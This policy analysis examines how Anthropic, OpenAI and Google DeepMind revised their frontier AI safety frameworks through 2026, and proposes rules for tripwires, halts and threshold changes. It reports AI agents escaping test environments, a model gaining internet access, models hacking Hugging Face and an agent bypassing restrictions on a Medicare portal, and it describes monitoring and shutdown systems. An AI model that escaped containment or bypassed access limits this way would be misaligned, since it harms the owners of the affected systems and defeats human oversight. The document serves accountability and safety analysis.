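| May 2026 (3.3) | Significant help with weapons far worse than COVID-19 | Replacing scarce experts on weapons at least as bad as COVID-19 | No figure given | Mixed |
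| July 2026 (3.4) | Twice the expected pace | Also twice the fastest sustained pace so far | One private indicator stood at 1.97 | Loosened |

### The 2024 revision

Anthropic rewrote its policy in October 2024 after reviewing how well it had followed the first version. Besides the gaps in elicitation and the missing buffer, Anthropic admitted that it had finished its latest tests three days late. It had also replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without first amending the text, which one reading of the policy required. Anthropic considered both lapses harmless because the extra days had gone into better elicitation and the new tasks were a stronger test of whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours.

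These explanations are believable, and a three-day delay is trivial, but Anthropic responded by lengthening the interval by three months. Its argument that rushed tests are bad tests supports a longer interval but doesn't show that it should be twice as long. Replacing the placeholder tasks is easier to defend, because they were meant to be replaced. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by publishing the new tasks before it ran them.

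The changes to the thresholds mattered more. Anthropic's first policy required ASL-3 safeguards for a model capable of *autonomous replication and adaptation*, roughly the ability to keep itself running and make copies of itself without human help. Anthropic later said it had chosen this threshold as a stopgap while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer believed these abilities, at the level it first considered, required ASL-3 safeguards. The version that made this change also added the AI research threshold, so the policy became looser on autonomous replication but stricter on AI research.

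Anthropic also stopped naming its tests in advance. When this was criticized, a commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* said that the 2023 policy had not specified any test in full detail either. If so, outsiders lost less than it seemed, because the earlier policy had also given them little to hold Anthropic to.

Anthropic's list of notable changes leaves out the one that later became most important. The first policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, traces how the second version broadened this exception. The new wording, in a footnote to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), allows Anthropic to lower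 its required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent measures and in a way that poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and press the American government to act. Such dangerous competition was much more likely to arise than the emergency described in the first policy.

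### The two revisions of spring 2025

The October 2024 threshold for AI research covered a model that could either fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher or cause what Anthropic called a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". In March 2025 the company split this into two thresholds. A model that could replace the researcher would need ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. A model that caused the acceleration would need at least ASL-4 security, which was supposed to stop states from stealing the weights. The split mostly clarified which safeguards each ability required. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme.

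In the same version, Anthropic withdrew its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It now considered this needlessly complex, because dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. That may well be a better way to organise the work, but Anthropic released its first ASL-3 model less than two months later, when the old promise would have required tests for ASL-4. The policy's changelog records the withdrawal, but the summary on Anthropic's public updates page calls the revision minor and mentions only the new promise.

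The May revision narrowed the required protection against theft by the company's own staff. Under version 2.1, Anthropic's ASL-3 security had to address most risks from insiders, except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) requires protection only against "basic" insider risk, which it defines as risk from people with neither permanent nor temporary access to the systems that process the weights. Anyone who has such access, or can request it, counts as a sophisticated insider and is outside the standard. The main text still lists "internal employees" among the people the standard protects against, and the exclusion of the employees best placed to steal a model appears only in a footnote.

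The change took effect on 14 May 2025, and Anthropic activated the standard on 22 May. The company argued that the threats behind ASL-3 did not justify protection against these insiders. For biological weapons, it worried that many people might use an unfiltered model, which it thought more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It added that only a few employees could steal the weights. For AI research, it worried that a model might sabotage work inside the company, which requires no theft.

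The argument about AI research is sound. The one about biological weapons is weaker, because a single employee who stole the weights and published them could give everyone an unfiltered model. Having few possible thieves makes theft less likely but does not limit the damage.

A later account by Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, suggests that feasibility may have been another reason for the May revision. In Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he recalls that some staff thought ASL-3 was supposed to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, a goal he thinks was unrealistic in the time available. He was not explaining the revision, but if feasibility did play a part, the changelog should have included that reason. Outsiders can challenge a claim that a safeguard is unnecessary by examining the threat. If the company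 admits that it could not build the safeguard in time, they also learn that some risk remains.

### Version 3.0

Anthropic replaced most of the policy on 24 February 2026. In version 2.2, Anthropic had promised not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It had also said that if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, it would first try temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those were inadequate, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until the security was in place.

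Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says the company cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. The recommendations now include security against state hackers, at the level the research organisation RAND calls SL4. Under version 2.2, Anthropic expected models that could substantially help a state weapons programme to need ASL-4 safeguards. For the nearest equivalent threshold in version 3.0, it promises protections "at least as strong" as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use.

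Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that the model is safe, and it would then have to match those competitors' safeguards. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often not know enough about its competitors to tell whether either situation applies. Karnofsky thinks these promises have little upside or downside as written.

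Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The rewrite also removed the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, while warning that this was becoming harder to establish. Crossing the threshold would not have forced a pause, so its removal mattered less than it may appear. ASL-3 security was already in place, and Anthropic had begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models, which covered much of what the written case would have contained. But the old policy required Anthropic to show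 that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level, while the new Risk Reports only have to describe the risk, "whatever it is", in Karnofsky's words.

Version 3.0 also removed radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing without a formal threshold. The one-line changelog entry refers readers to the announcement, which does not mention these removals. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may no longer consider these risks likely to result in catastrophe. That would be a respectable reason, but neither the changelog nor the announcement gives it.

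The main threshold for biological and chemical weapons also became a little narrower. It had covered help to people with basic technical training who wanted such weapons. It now covers only weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages", so a model that helped someone make a crude poison would no longer cross it.

Anthropic weakened its commitments to stop, but it promised to publish more. Every three to six months it must release a Risk Report, which also covers models used only inside the company if they pose significant extra risk. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals and report whether it meets them. If it concludes that the risk from the whole industry is high and goes ahead partly because its competitors would do so anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

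### The rewordings of 2026

Anthropic changed the policy four more times by July. Version 3.2, in April, let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. The other three versions changed thresholds.

On its updates page, Anthropic described version 3.1 as a clarification that did not significantly change the substance. It said the same in the changelog but acknowledged "some substantive changes" in the AI research threshold. The most important change was to the baseline. The test in version 3.0 was whether a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one. In version 2.2, Anthropic had estimated that rate as a 35-fold gain a year, the product of 4.2 from computing power, 2.8 from better algorithms and 3 from improvements after the main training. Two years' progress in one would therefore be a gain of 35², or about 1,200 times, which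 Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) instead compares progress with the pace the company would expect without much help from AI. In its worked example that pace is a ninefold gain a year, so the threshold is 81-fold. At the old rate, an 81-fold gain would take

log 81 ÷ log 35 ≈ 1.24 years.

With those figures, the new threshold would be much easier to reach than the old one. If the true pace without AI were faster than 35-fold a year, it would be harder. The ninefold figure is only an illustration and leaves out improvements after the main training, so it doesn't show whether the new threshold is easier or harder to reach. That depends on a baseline that the policy doesn't give.

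Version 3.1 also added another way to cross the threshold, by replacing the whole research staff at a competitive cost. This addition can only have made the threshold stricter. The version also made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause even where the policy does not require it to.

In May, Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in version 3.3. The old threshold covered significant help to a capable team, but only with weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The new one covers weapons as damaging as COVID-19, but the model has to substitute for a world-leading specialist. A model that greatly helped a capable team without replacing its specialist might therefore have crossed the old threshold and not the new one, while a model that could replace the specialist on a weapon no worse than COVID-19 would cross only the new one. Anthropic said it wanted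 to follow the threat more closely, and a threshold based on the scarcest expertise does that. But without an estimate of what its models could do in May, outsiders can't tell which change mattered, the lower damage level or the stricter expertise requirement.

Version 3.4, in July, made the AI research threshold harder to meet in two ways. Progress already had to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect, and it now also has to be twice the fastest pace the company has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. If that earlier pace was 20% faster than the expected pace, progress has to reach 2.4 times the expected pace to cross the threshold, up from 2 times. A continuing trend also now has to be one that "seems likely to lead" to further acceleration, rather than one that "could lead" to it.

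The added comparison fits Anthropic's aim of not counting AI tools that merely offset a slowdown elsewhere, but its timing raises a concern. The change took effect on 8 July, one week before the end of the period covered by the August Risk Report, and one private indicator put the acceleration for that period at 1.97. No public evidence shows that the measurement influenced the change, and Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later anyway. But a company that raises a threshold while a measurement is close to it should publish the result under both wordings, and Anthropic did not do so in August.

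The same version reduced the number of people inside Anthropic who can check a report. All staff with regular clearance used to receive the unredacted text, and Anthropic had counted on them to object if the public version left out too much. Now it has to share that text with at least 200 employees. Anthropic said it made the change because some of the material is sensitive and the company has grown. It also promised to disclose, in general terms, when it has redacted something.

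### OpenAI's changes

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked four kinds of danger, including persuasion. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or lower on all of them with safeguards in place. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scored Medium on persuasion, the highest score that allowed release.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework no longer tracks persuasion. The company planned to handle the danger through its usage rules, such as restrictions on political campaigning, and by investigating misuse. Dropping persuasion is consistent with the framework's exclusion of slow-building harms, but it loosened the policy, because even a very high persuasion score would no longer trigger the framework's safeguards.

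The same revision added a clause that allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's footnote, which did not require the company to show that lowering its safeguards would leave the overall risk about the same. But OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk would increase. If several companies have similar clauses, a second company can also cite a careless company's release of a dangerous model to lower its own safeguards, and a third can then cite both.

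In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had treated the model as reaching the framework's High threshold for cyber attacks, and the group said the framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI had omitted. The group argued that this also broke SB 53, a new Californian law that requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex could do.

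OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because a model that cannot act alone for long has fewer chances to do serious harm on its own. But OpenAI explained this reading in the documents that accompanied the release, when it already had a model to which the stricter reading would have applied. Unless the company had always meant the rule this way, it loosened the rule without changing the framework's text. Changelogs don't record changes in interpretation, so a clarification is much more convincing if the company publishes it before it has a model that benefits.

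OpenAI handled its next revision better. It announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework, while it was still deciding whether Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber attacks. A quick rewrite could have changed the threshold before that decision, but OpenAI judged Astra by the 2025 wording.

### Google DeepMind's changes

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. In the February version, the company recommended a level of security for each threshold and added a first approach to handling models that might deceive their overseers. It also presented some of the measures as recommendations for the industry and warned that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted something similar. This condition was broader than Anthropic's or OpenAI's at the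 time, because it covered the whole framework and could apply even if no competitor did anything dangerous.

In September Google DeepMind tightened its framework in two ways. It added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion five months earlier. Google DeepMind also extended its safety reviews to some large-scale uses of models inside the company.

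All three companies therefore had a published condition about competitors by April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's version 3.0.

### The argument over version 3.0

Karnofsky gives the fullest defence of the rewrite. He led it and had pushed for it since February 2025, though he wrote in a personal capacity. In his account, staff generally understood the old policy to mean that models past the higher thresholds would need protection against states. He saw no plausible way to provide this within two years unless Anthropic paused development, perhaps for years, or gave security so much priority that the effect was much the same.

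He thinks a pause by one company would probably achieve little. The evidence of danger would still be unclear, so the company would seem alarmist, and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He can imagine circumstances in which stopping alone would be right, but does not think he could define them well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

Anthropic's case rests partly on how hard the security would be to build. It cites RAND's conclusion that SL5 security is currently impossible, but the standard Anthropic moved to the industry recommendations is SL4, one level lower. Karnofsky believes SL4 is also infeasible for a company that wants to keep developing models quickly. He may be right, but the RAND quotation does not show this.

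Karnofsky's other main argument is that the higher thresholds made it harder to assess models honestly. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one, its policy would have required a pause or slowdown that could have severely damaged the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure before it grew.

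The record partly supports him. Anthropic has twice treated a threshold as crossed without conclusive evidence, and both times the consequences for the company were light. In May 2025, under the old rules, it did so for the biological weapons threshold when it had affordable safeguards ready. In November 2026, under the new rules, it declared that it had met the AI research threshold, and the declaration did not by itself stop anything. But in August 2026, when the consequences were just as light, it reported that it was below the AI research threshold even though the evidence was nearly even, so lower stakes had not made it eager to declare a crossing. Reducing the consequences of a declaration also has a drawback, because a threshold that triggers little protects people less, however candidly the company reports on it.

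Critics object that Anthropic withdrew a public promise when it began to constrain the company. Some recall employees repeatedly telling them that the policy was binding and citing this as a reason to trust Anthropic. Others say people chose jobs partly because of the policy. Karnofsky replies that he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom. But he concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing even if other companies did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

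He answers the charge of a broken promise by saying that the policy always had an escape clause and that Anthropic could always revise it. Both points are true. METR's original proposal for such policies had also suggested an exception for cases where other developers rushed ahead. So anyone who thought the promise was unconditional had misread it, though Anthropic had somewhat encouraged that misreading.

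Version 3.0 changed the default level of safeguards, even though the old policy already had an escape clause. Anthropic previously began with strong safeguards and needed evidence of a competitor's dangerous conduct to lower them. As Williams and Freund point out, it now begins with weaker safeguards and raises them only if others do the same or it has a clear lead. Anthropic seldom has good information about its competitors, so it will usually keep the safeguards it starts with. To use the old clause, it also had to acknowledge publicly that AI systems, including its own, were imposing serious risk. Anthropic never invoked the clause and instead rewrote the policy.

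Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic had to use the exception. He decided against it because staff would have been working from two incompatible plans, and because a last-minute change would have suggested to other companies that they could drop any commitment once it became inconvenient. Changing early was probably better for that reason, and it gave outsiders time to object. It also meant Anthropic never had to show that a competitor's behaviour justified the change.

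The critics' description of the timing is close to Anthropic's own. Anthropic said it wanted to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". Less than nine months later, it announced that it had met the AI research threshold, so Karnofsky was right that the higher thresholds might be close. The wording had changed too much to be sure that Anthropic would have crossed the old threshold for dramatic acceleration. If it had, version 2.2 would have required at least ASL-4 security, and without that security Anthropic would have had to stop, use the escape clause or rewrite the policy under pressure. The critics were therefore right that Anthropic dropped the promise shortly before it might have mattered.

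Williams and Freund first viewed version 3.0 negatively but became more positive as they studied it. They had worried most about the loss of the commitment to pause, because breaking it would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, whereas admitting to high risk in a report will not cause the same reaction. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They compare three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and later use the escape clause, or drop it openly and add other measures. They prefer the last because the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it was not.

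Their list leaves out some intermediate options, although they suggest a few themselves. Anthropic could have committed to a minimum budget or number of staff for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain level. Neither commitment would have depended on what competitors did. Anthropic could also have promised a short, fixed delay after crossing a threshold, which would have been far less of a burden than an open-ended pause.

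They changed their minds mainly because of the roadmap and the Risk Reports, and two reports since then provide some evidence of how useful these are. In one, from August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that filters had been off on its contractors' platforms and corrected its February estimate, which is the candour that Williams and Freund hoped for. In the same report, Anthropic described an acceleration by a factor of almost two as less than two, which bears out their concern that it still chooses what to reveal and assesses its own work.

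They also feared that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return. OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had competitor clauses, so they did not need an excuse to add them. But Anthropic, which had started the practice of publishing such commitments, was now arguing publicly that no developer should be expected to stop alone. That argument implies that only governments can bring about the stronger safeguards, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic has pushed for regulation less than it should, given that argument. Karnofsky agrees that society cannot leave the matter to the companies, but he treats weak political support for regulation as a fact that the policy has to work around. One reader quoted beneath his post had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments and was more disappointed by that attitude than by the weakening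 itself.

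## Fixing the response and the rules for changing the line

When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its AI research threshold, its policy did not require it to stop anything. A defeating observation binds a company only if the company has written down what it will do, how soon, who decides, who will be told, and what evidence would end the action. The company also needs rules for changing the entry, or it can rewrite the response as soon as the response becomes burdensome.

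### What the response has to include

The right action depends on which claim has failed. If testers get past the imagined chatbot's filters, its maker can limit biology answers to vetted users until it has a better filter. If the filters were the last safeguard and nobody can repair them quickly, the maker has to withdraw the chatbot. If the danger arises inside the company, as when a model breaks out of a test environment, the company has to stop the training run, because taking the public version offline doesn't help. None of these steps helps once someone has stolen the weights, so a tripwire for theft has to respond to an earlier sign, such as an unexplained attempt to copy them.

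METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares company policies and lists conditions for halting development among the features they share. But companies usually promise to halt without specifying how fast they must stop or who gives the order.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a more complete rule. A monitoring system watches training and tests in which the company's more capable models use tools. If it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule has a trigger, a deadline, an action and named teams, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The rule doesn't specify what evidence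 would let the activity resume or who outside the company would be told. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models does.

About a month later, on 20 September, a research model in a restricted training environment gained limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, OpenAI missed its deadline by about two hours. Nearly all the delay came after the alert was acknowledged, the stage that companies' published policies cover least.

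OpenAI has since built a central halt called Control Room. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt the job. Output from the most capable research models now also stops if Control Room itself becomes unavailable. The 35 seconds start with the instruction, so OpenAI should also time the whole interval from violation to stop, which it could do with unannounced drills. It would need 59 drills in a row without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the halt fails less than 5% of the time.

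Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. That process is reasonable for a release decision, which can take weeks, but far too slow for a run that is already misbehaving. It would make sense to let any engineer on duty stop a run, but to require approval from someone with no responsibility for the launch before restarting it. The rule should also cover what happens if the person who decides does not answer. The safer default is that the action set in advance goes ahead.

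The list of people to notify should be written down for the same reason. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal, and the authorities learned of it only in September. OpenAI's staff can now flag incidents for possible disclosure, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements, but the company still decides each time whether to tell anyone. For events on a published list, it could automatically notify the owner of the affected system and an outside reviewer.

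### How the action affects reporting

The more serious the consequences of raising an alarm, the more reason people have not to raise it. Karnofsky described this pressure from inside Anthropic, and Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects it to affect testing as well. If outside auditors can halt a company whose safety argument fails to convince them, the company has a reason to avoid tests in which its models might behave badly, such as cyber evaluations, and to keep models in-house, where the public can't see what they do. Everyone might then feel safer while knowing less about the most capable models.

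Mild responses have the opposite problem, since a company can admit to anything when admitting it has no consequences. Responding in stages is one compromise. The screening test described earlier flagged 575 of 10,000 models, although only 80 of the 575 were dangerous. If every alarm meant a three-month halt, the company would halt about seven times for each dangerous model it caught, and managers would soon press the testers for fewer alarms. In a staged response, the first alarm would only hold the release for a week while other staff ran a second, independent test with the same error rates. If only a second alarm led to a halt, the company would halt 89 times, and 64 of those halts would be for dangerous models.

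However, the second test wrongly clears 16 of the 80. Where a single miss could be catastrophic, that is too many, and the company should either halt on the first alarm or pay for a better second test. But for most tripwires, a staged response seems likely to produce more honest reporting, because the person who raises the alarm is asking for a week to run a second test rather than an immediate halt.

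Westover prefers limits that apply whether or not anyone has judged a model dangerous, such as a ban on using any model for AI research until six months after it was made. Nobody has to admit that a model is dangerous for the ban to apply, so nobody gains by testing it badly. Anthropic is trying a much shorter wait. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. A fixed wait is easy to check but treats harmless and dangerous models alike, so a company would still need tripwires to find the models that require more than a wait.

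### The pauses and delays of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in 2026, and it is worth asking each time whether something they had already written called for it.

In August, OpenAI paused *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold after the two weeks. OpenAI attributed the pause to the July breakout and to the early evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level for cyber attacks. In the breakout, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's models hacked the AI model host Hugging Face and four other services.

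A written rule covered the second cause. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, even one that OpenAI never plans to release, and calls for a halt until the company has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence, which was more cautious than waiting for proof. The framework's thresholds did not cover the first cause, because they describe capabilities and the breach was something models had done. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports OpenAI's position that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. That may be true, but outsiders still cannot tell whether either cause alone would have been enough.

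The September pause had a clearer trigger, because the August rule already called for staff to stop the run that reached the internet. OpenAI went well beyond the rule and suspended training and evaluation of all its most capable models until 1 October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", but confidence is hard to check. TechSpot reports more definite conditions. OpenAI would first validate its fixes and finish further adversarial testing, and it would also abandon the affected model's run and start a new one. An outside reviewer with access could confirm each of these.

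In the same month OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model, which had become more persistent in completing tasks, "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI evidently had a standard, and it applied that standard against its own commercial interest. But the statement gave no score or rate, so nobody outside the company could tell how far the model had fallen short or whether the next one met the same standard.

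Anthropic's delay was different because no incident had prompted it and the company's scaling policy did not require it. On 30 November its chief executive announced that the company had put off *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to at least January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from model development to safety projects. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) adds that it paused the general release of new advanced models.

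| What the company did | Reason it gave | Earlier written trigger | Condition for ending it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: paused some reinforcement learning | The Hugging Face breach, and signs that Astra was Critical | For Astra, yes; for the breach, no capability threshold applied | For the largest run, tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI, September: paused training of its most capable models | A model gained internet access | For that run, yes; the wider pause went beyond the rule | Validated fixes and further adversarial testing |
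| OpenAI, September: held back GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short on safety | A bar with no public cut-off | Meeting the bar |
| Anthropic, November: delayed pretraining | Better security and alignment | None | Satisfactory progress by January |

The last condition is the vaguest. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the chief executive as ready to wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic could have named a result that would satisfy it, such as an outside team trying for a month and failing to reach the weights. Amodei also wrote in the essay that announced the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that if Anthropic ever stopped believing it was possible to build AI safely, "we would stop". This is an if-then commitment, but its condition is a change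 of belief, and the sentence doesn't name any observation that would cause that change.

A company can be right to act without a trigger, and one that stopped only when its rules forced it to would be more dangerous. But outsiders can learn little from a voluntary delay about what the company will do next time. The benefit of a delay also depends on what work continues during it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the six-week delay, with research continuing, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. In the same model, the 14-day wait would postpone one milestone in AI automation by about two weeks and another by about four if Anthropic kept it up. Lifland's group wants a much longer slowdown and thinks its estimate for the six-week delay is slightly too low. Anthropic delayed mainly to make time for security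 work, which the estimate doesn't measure.

OpenAI also began to make its safety arguments earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, and calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". By November, a model and its safeguards had to pass a safety review before moving from research to staff use, and another before public release. This partly answers safety engineers' complaint that AI companies write their safety arguments only when a model is finished. But a review at the start of a run can go out of date while the run continues, so each safety case should also specify what would cause permission to be withdrawn partway through.

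### What the law adds

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to TensorFeed, it applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Those developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk and what would lead them to update those thresholds. If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

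The statute requires a company to describe its approach to thresholds, but not to name the observations that would show its model is unsafe. A threshold such as "meaningful help to a novice" can satisfy the requirement. The statute's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It mostly covers events that injure or kill someone, along with cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A model that escaped onto the internet but harmed nobody might well not count.

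New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks and to publish them again after a material change, but it sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois has passed a similar law that adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor can establish whether a company followed its framework, but can check whether it honoured tripwires only if the framework contains them.

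The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring companies to state defeating observations. The code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes the second draft, which asked companies to define tiers of risk clearly and, where possible, on a scale that allows comparison between companies. Under the final version, companies that use such tiers must make them measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. Companies must also tell the EU's AI Office under what reasonably foreseeable conditions their justification for accepting the risk would no longer hold. However, they can list a condition such as "attackers become more skilled" without giving a cut-off or date, or naming anyone to watch for it. The report goes to the AI Office,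 and the public may never see it in full.

British guidance was already more exact in 2023, though it has no legal force. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* advises companies to set thresholds and safeguards in advance and to be ready to pause if the safeguards are missing. Pistillo quotes its recommendation to define thresholds through "specific, testable observations" that several observers with the same information would agree on.

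Stelling and colleagues point out that new laws increasingly treat companies' own frameworks as a way to hold them to account. But if a company can be penalized for breaking a precise promise and not for making a vague one, its lawyers will prefer vague promises. A legislature could remove the advantage of vagueness by requiring companies to state, for every main safety claim, at least one observation, with a cut-off, that would count against it.

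Courts can also impose a response after an incident. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped test environments, and EconoTimes reports that the state wants an order requiring safeguards. Amodei has asked for a power that would work sooner, by blocking models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). That would turn an if-then commitment into law. Lifland supports giving governments the power to block models but expects contested judgement calls, because nobody yet knows how to assess the risk reliably.

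### Outside evaluators and redactions

An observation is much harder for a company to hide if an outsider makes it. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

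Anthropic has compared its evaluators to bank examiners. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. The objection is fair, since METR can publish a finding but can't fine Anthropic or stop a training run. A company could give its evaluators some of that force by agreeing in a contract that a finding from them counts as the defeating observation and triggers the listed action. The company could still break the contract, but it would have to do so openly.

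Both parties need to agree on limits to redactions before anyone knows the result. A company has good reasons to withhold details of its training methods or of a weakness that attackers could use, but no comparable reason to withhold whether a listed observation occurred, when it occurred, which version of the wording applied, and whether the company acted by the deadline. The parties could agree that neither may redact those facts. That agreement wouldn't have restored the evidence missing from METR's November report, but publishing a dated verdict is far better than publishing nothing. Publication delays need a limit too, since a report that comes out after a model's release can't affect the decision to release it.

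### Rules for changing a threshold

The changes described in the previous section suggest five rules, which apply mainly to loosening a threshold. A company should be free to tighten one at any time.

1. Publish a dated redline, a copy of the text that marks every addition and deletion, with a reason for each. It has to include definitions, footnotes and any new interpretation of old wording.
2. Do not loosen a threshold while a result is pending. Since a large company nearly always has some test under way, the practical version is that a looser threshold applies only to models whose training starts after the change.
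3. For the next year, report each result under the old wording as well as the new.
4. Get approval from an outside body that can see the unredacted results and has no stake in the launch.
5. Give notice, for example 60 days, before the change takes effect. The 30 days in California's law run after the change, when objections come too late to prevent it.

Companies will disagree with their critics about which changes loosen a threshold. A simple check is to apply the old and new wordings to the last ten results. If any result crosses the old threshold but not the new one, the change counts as a loosening, even if it is stricter in other ways. The check will miss a loosening if none of the ten results falls between the two thresholds, so the outside body should also try it on invented results near the threshold.

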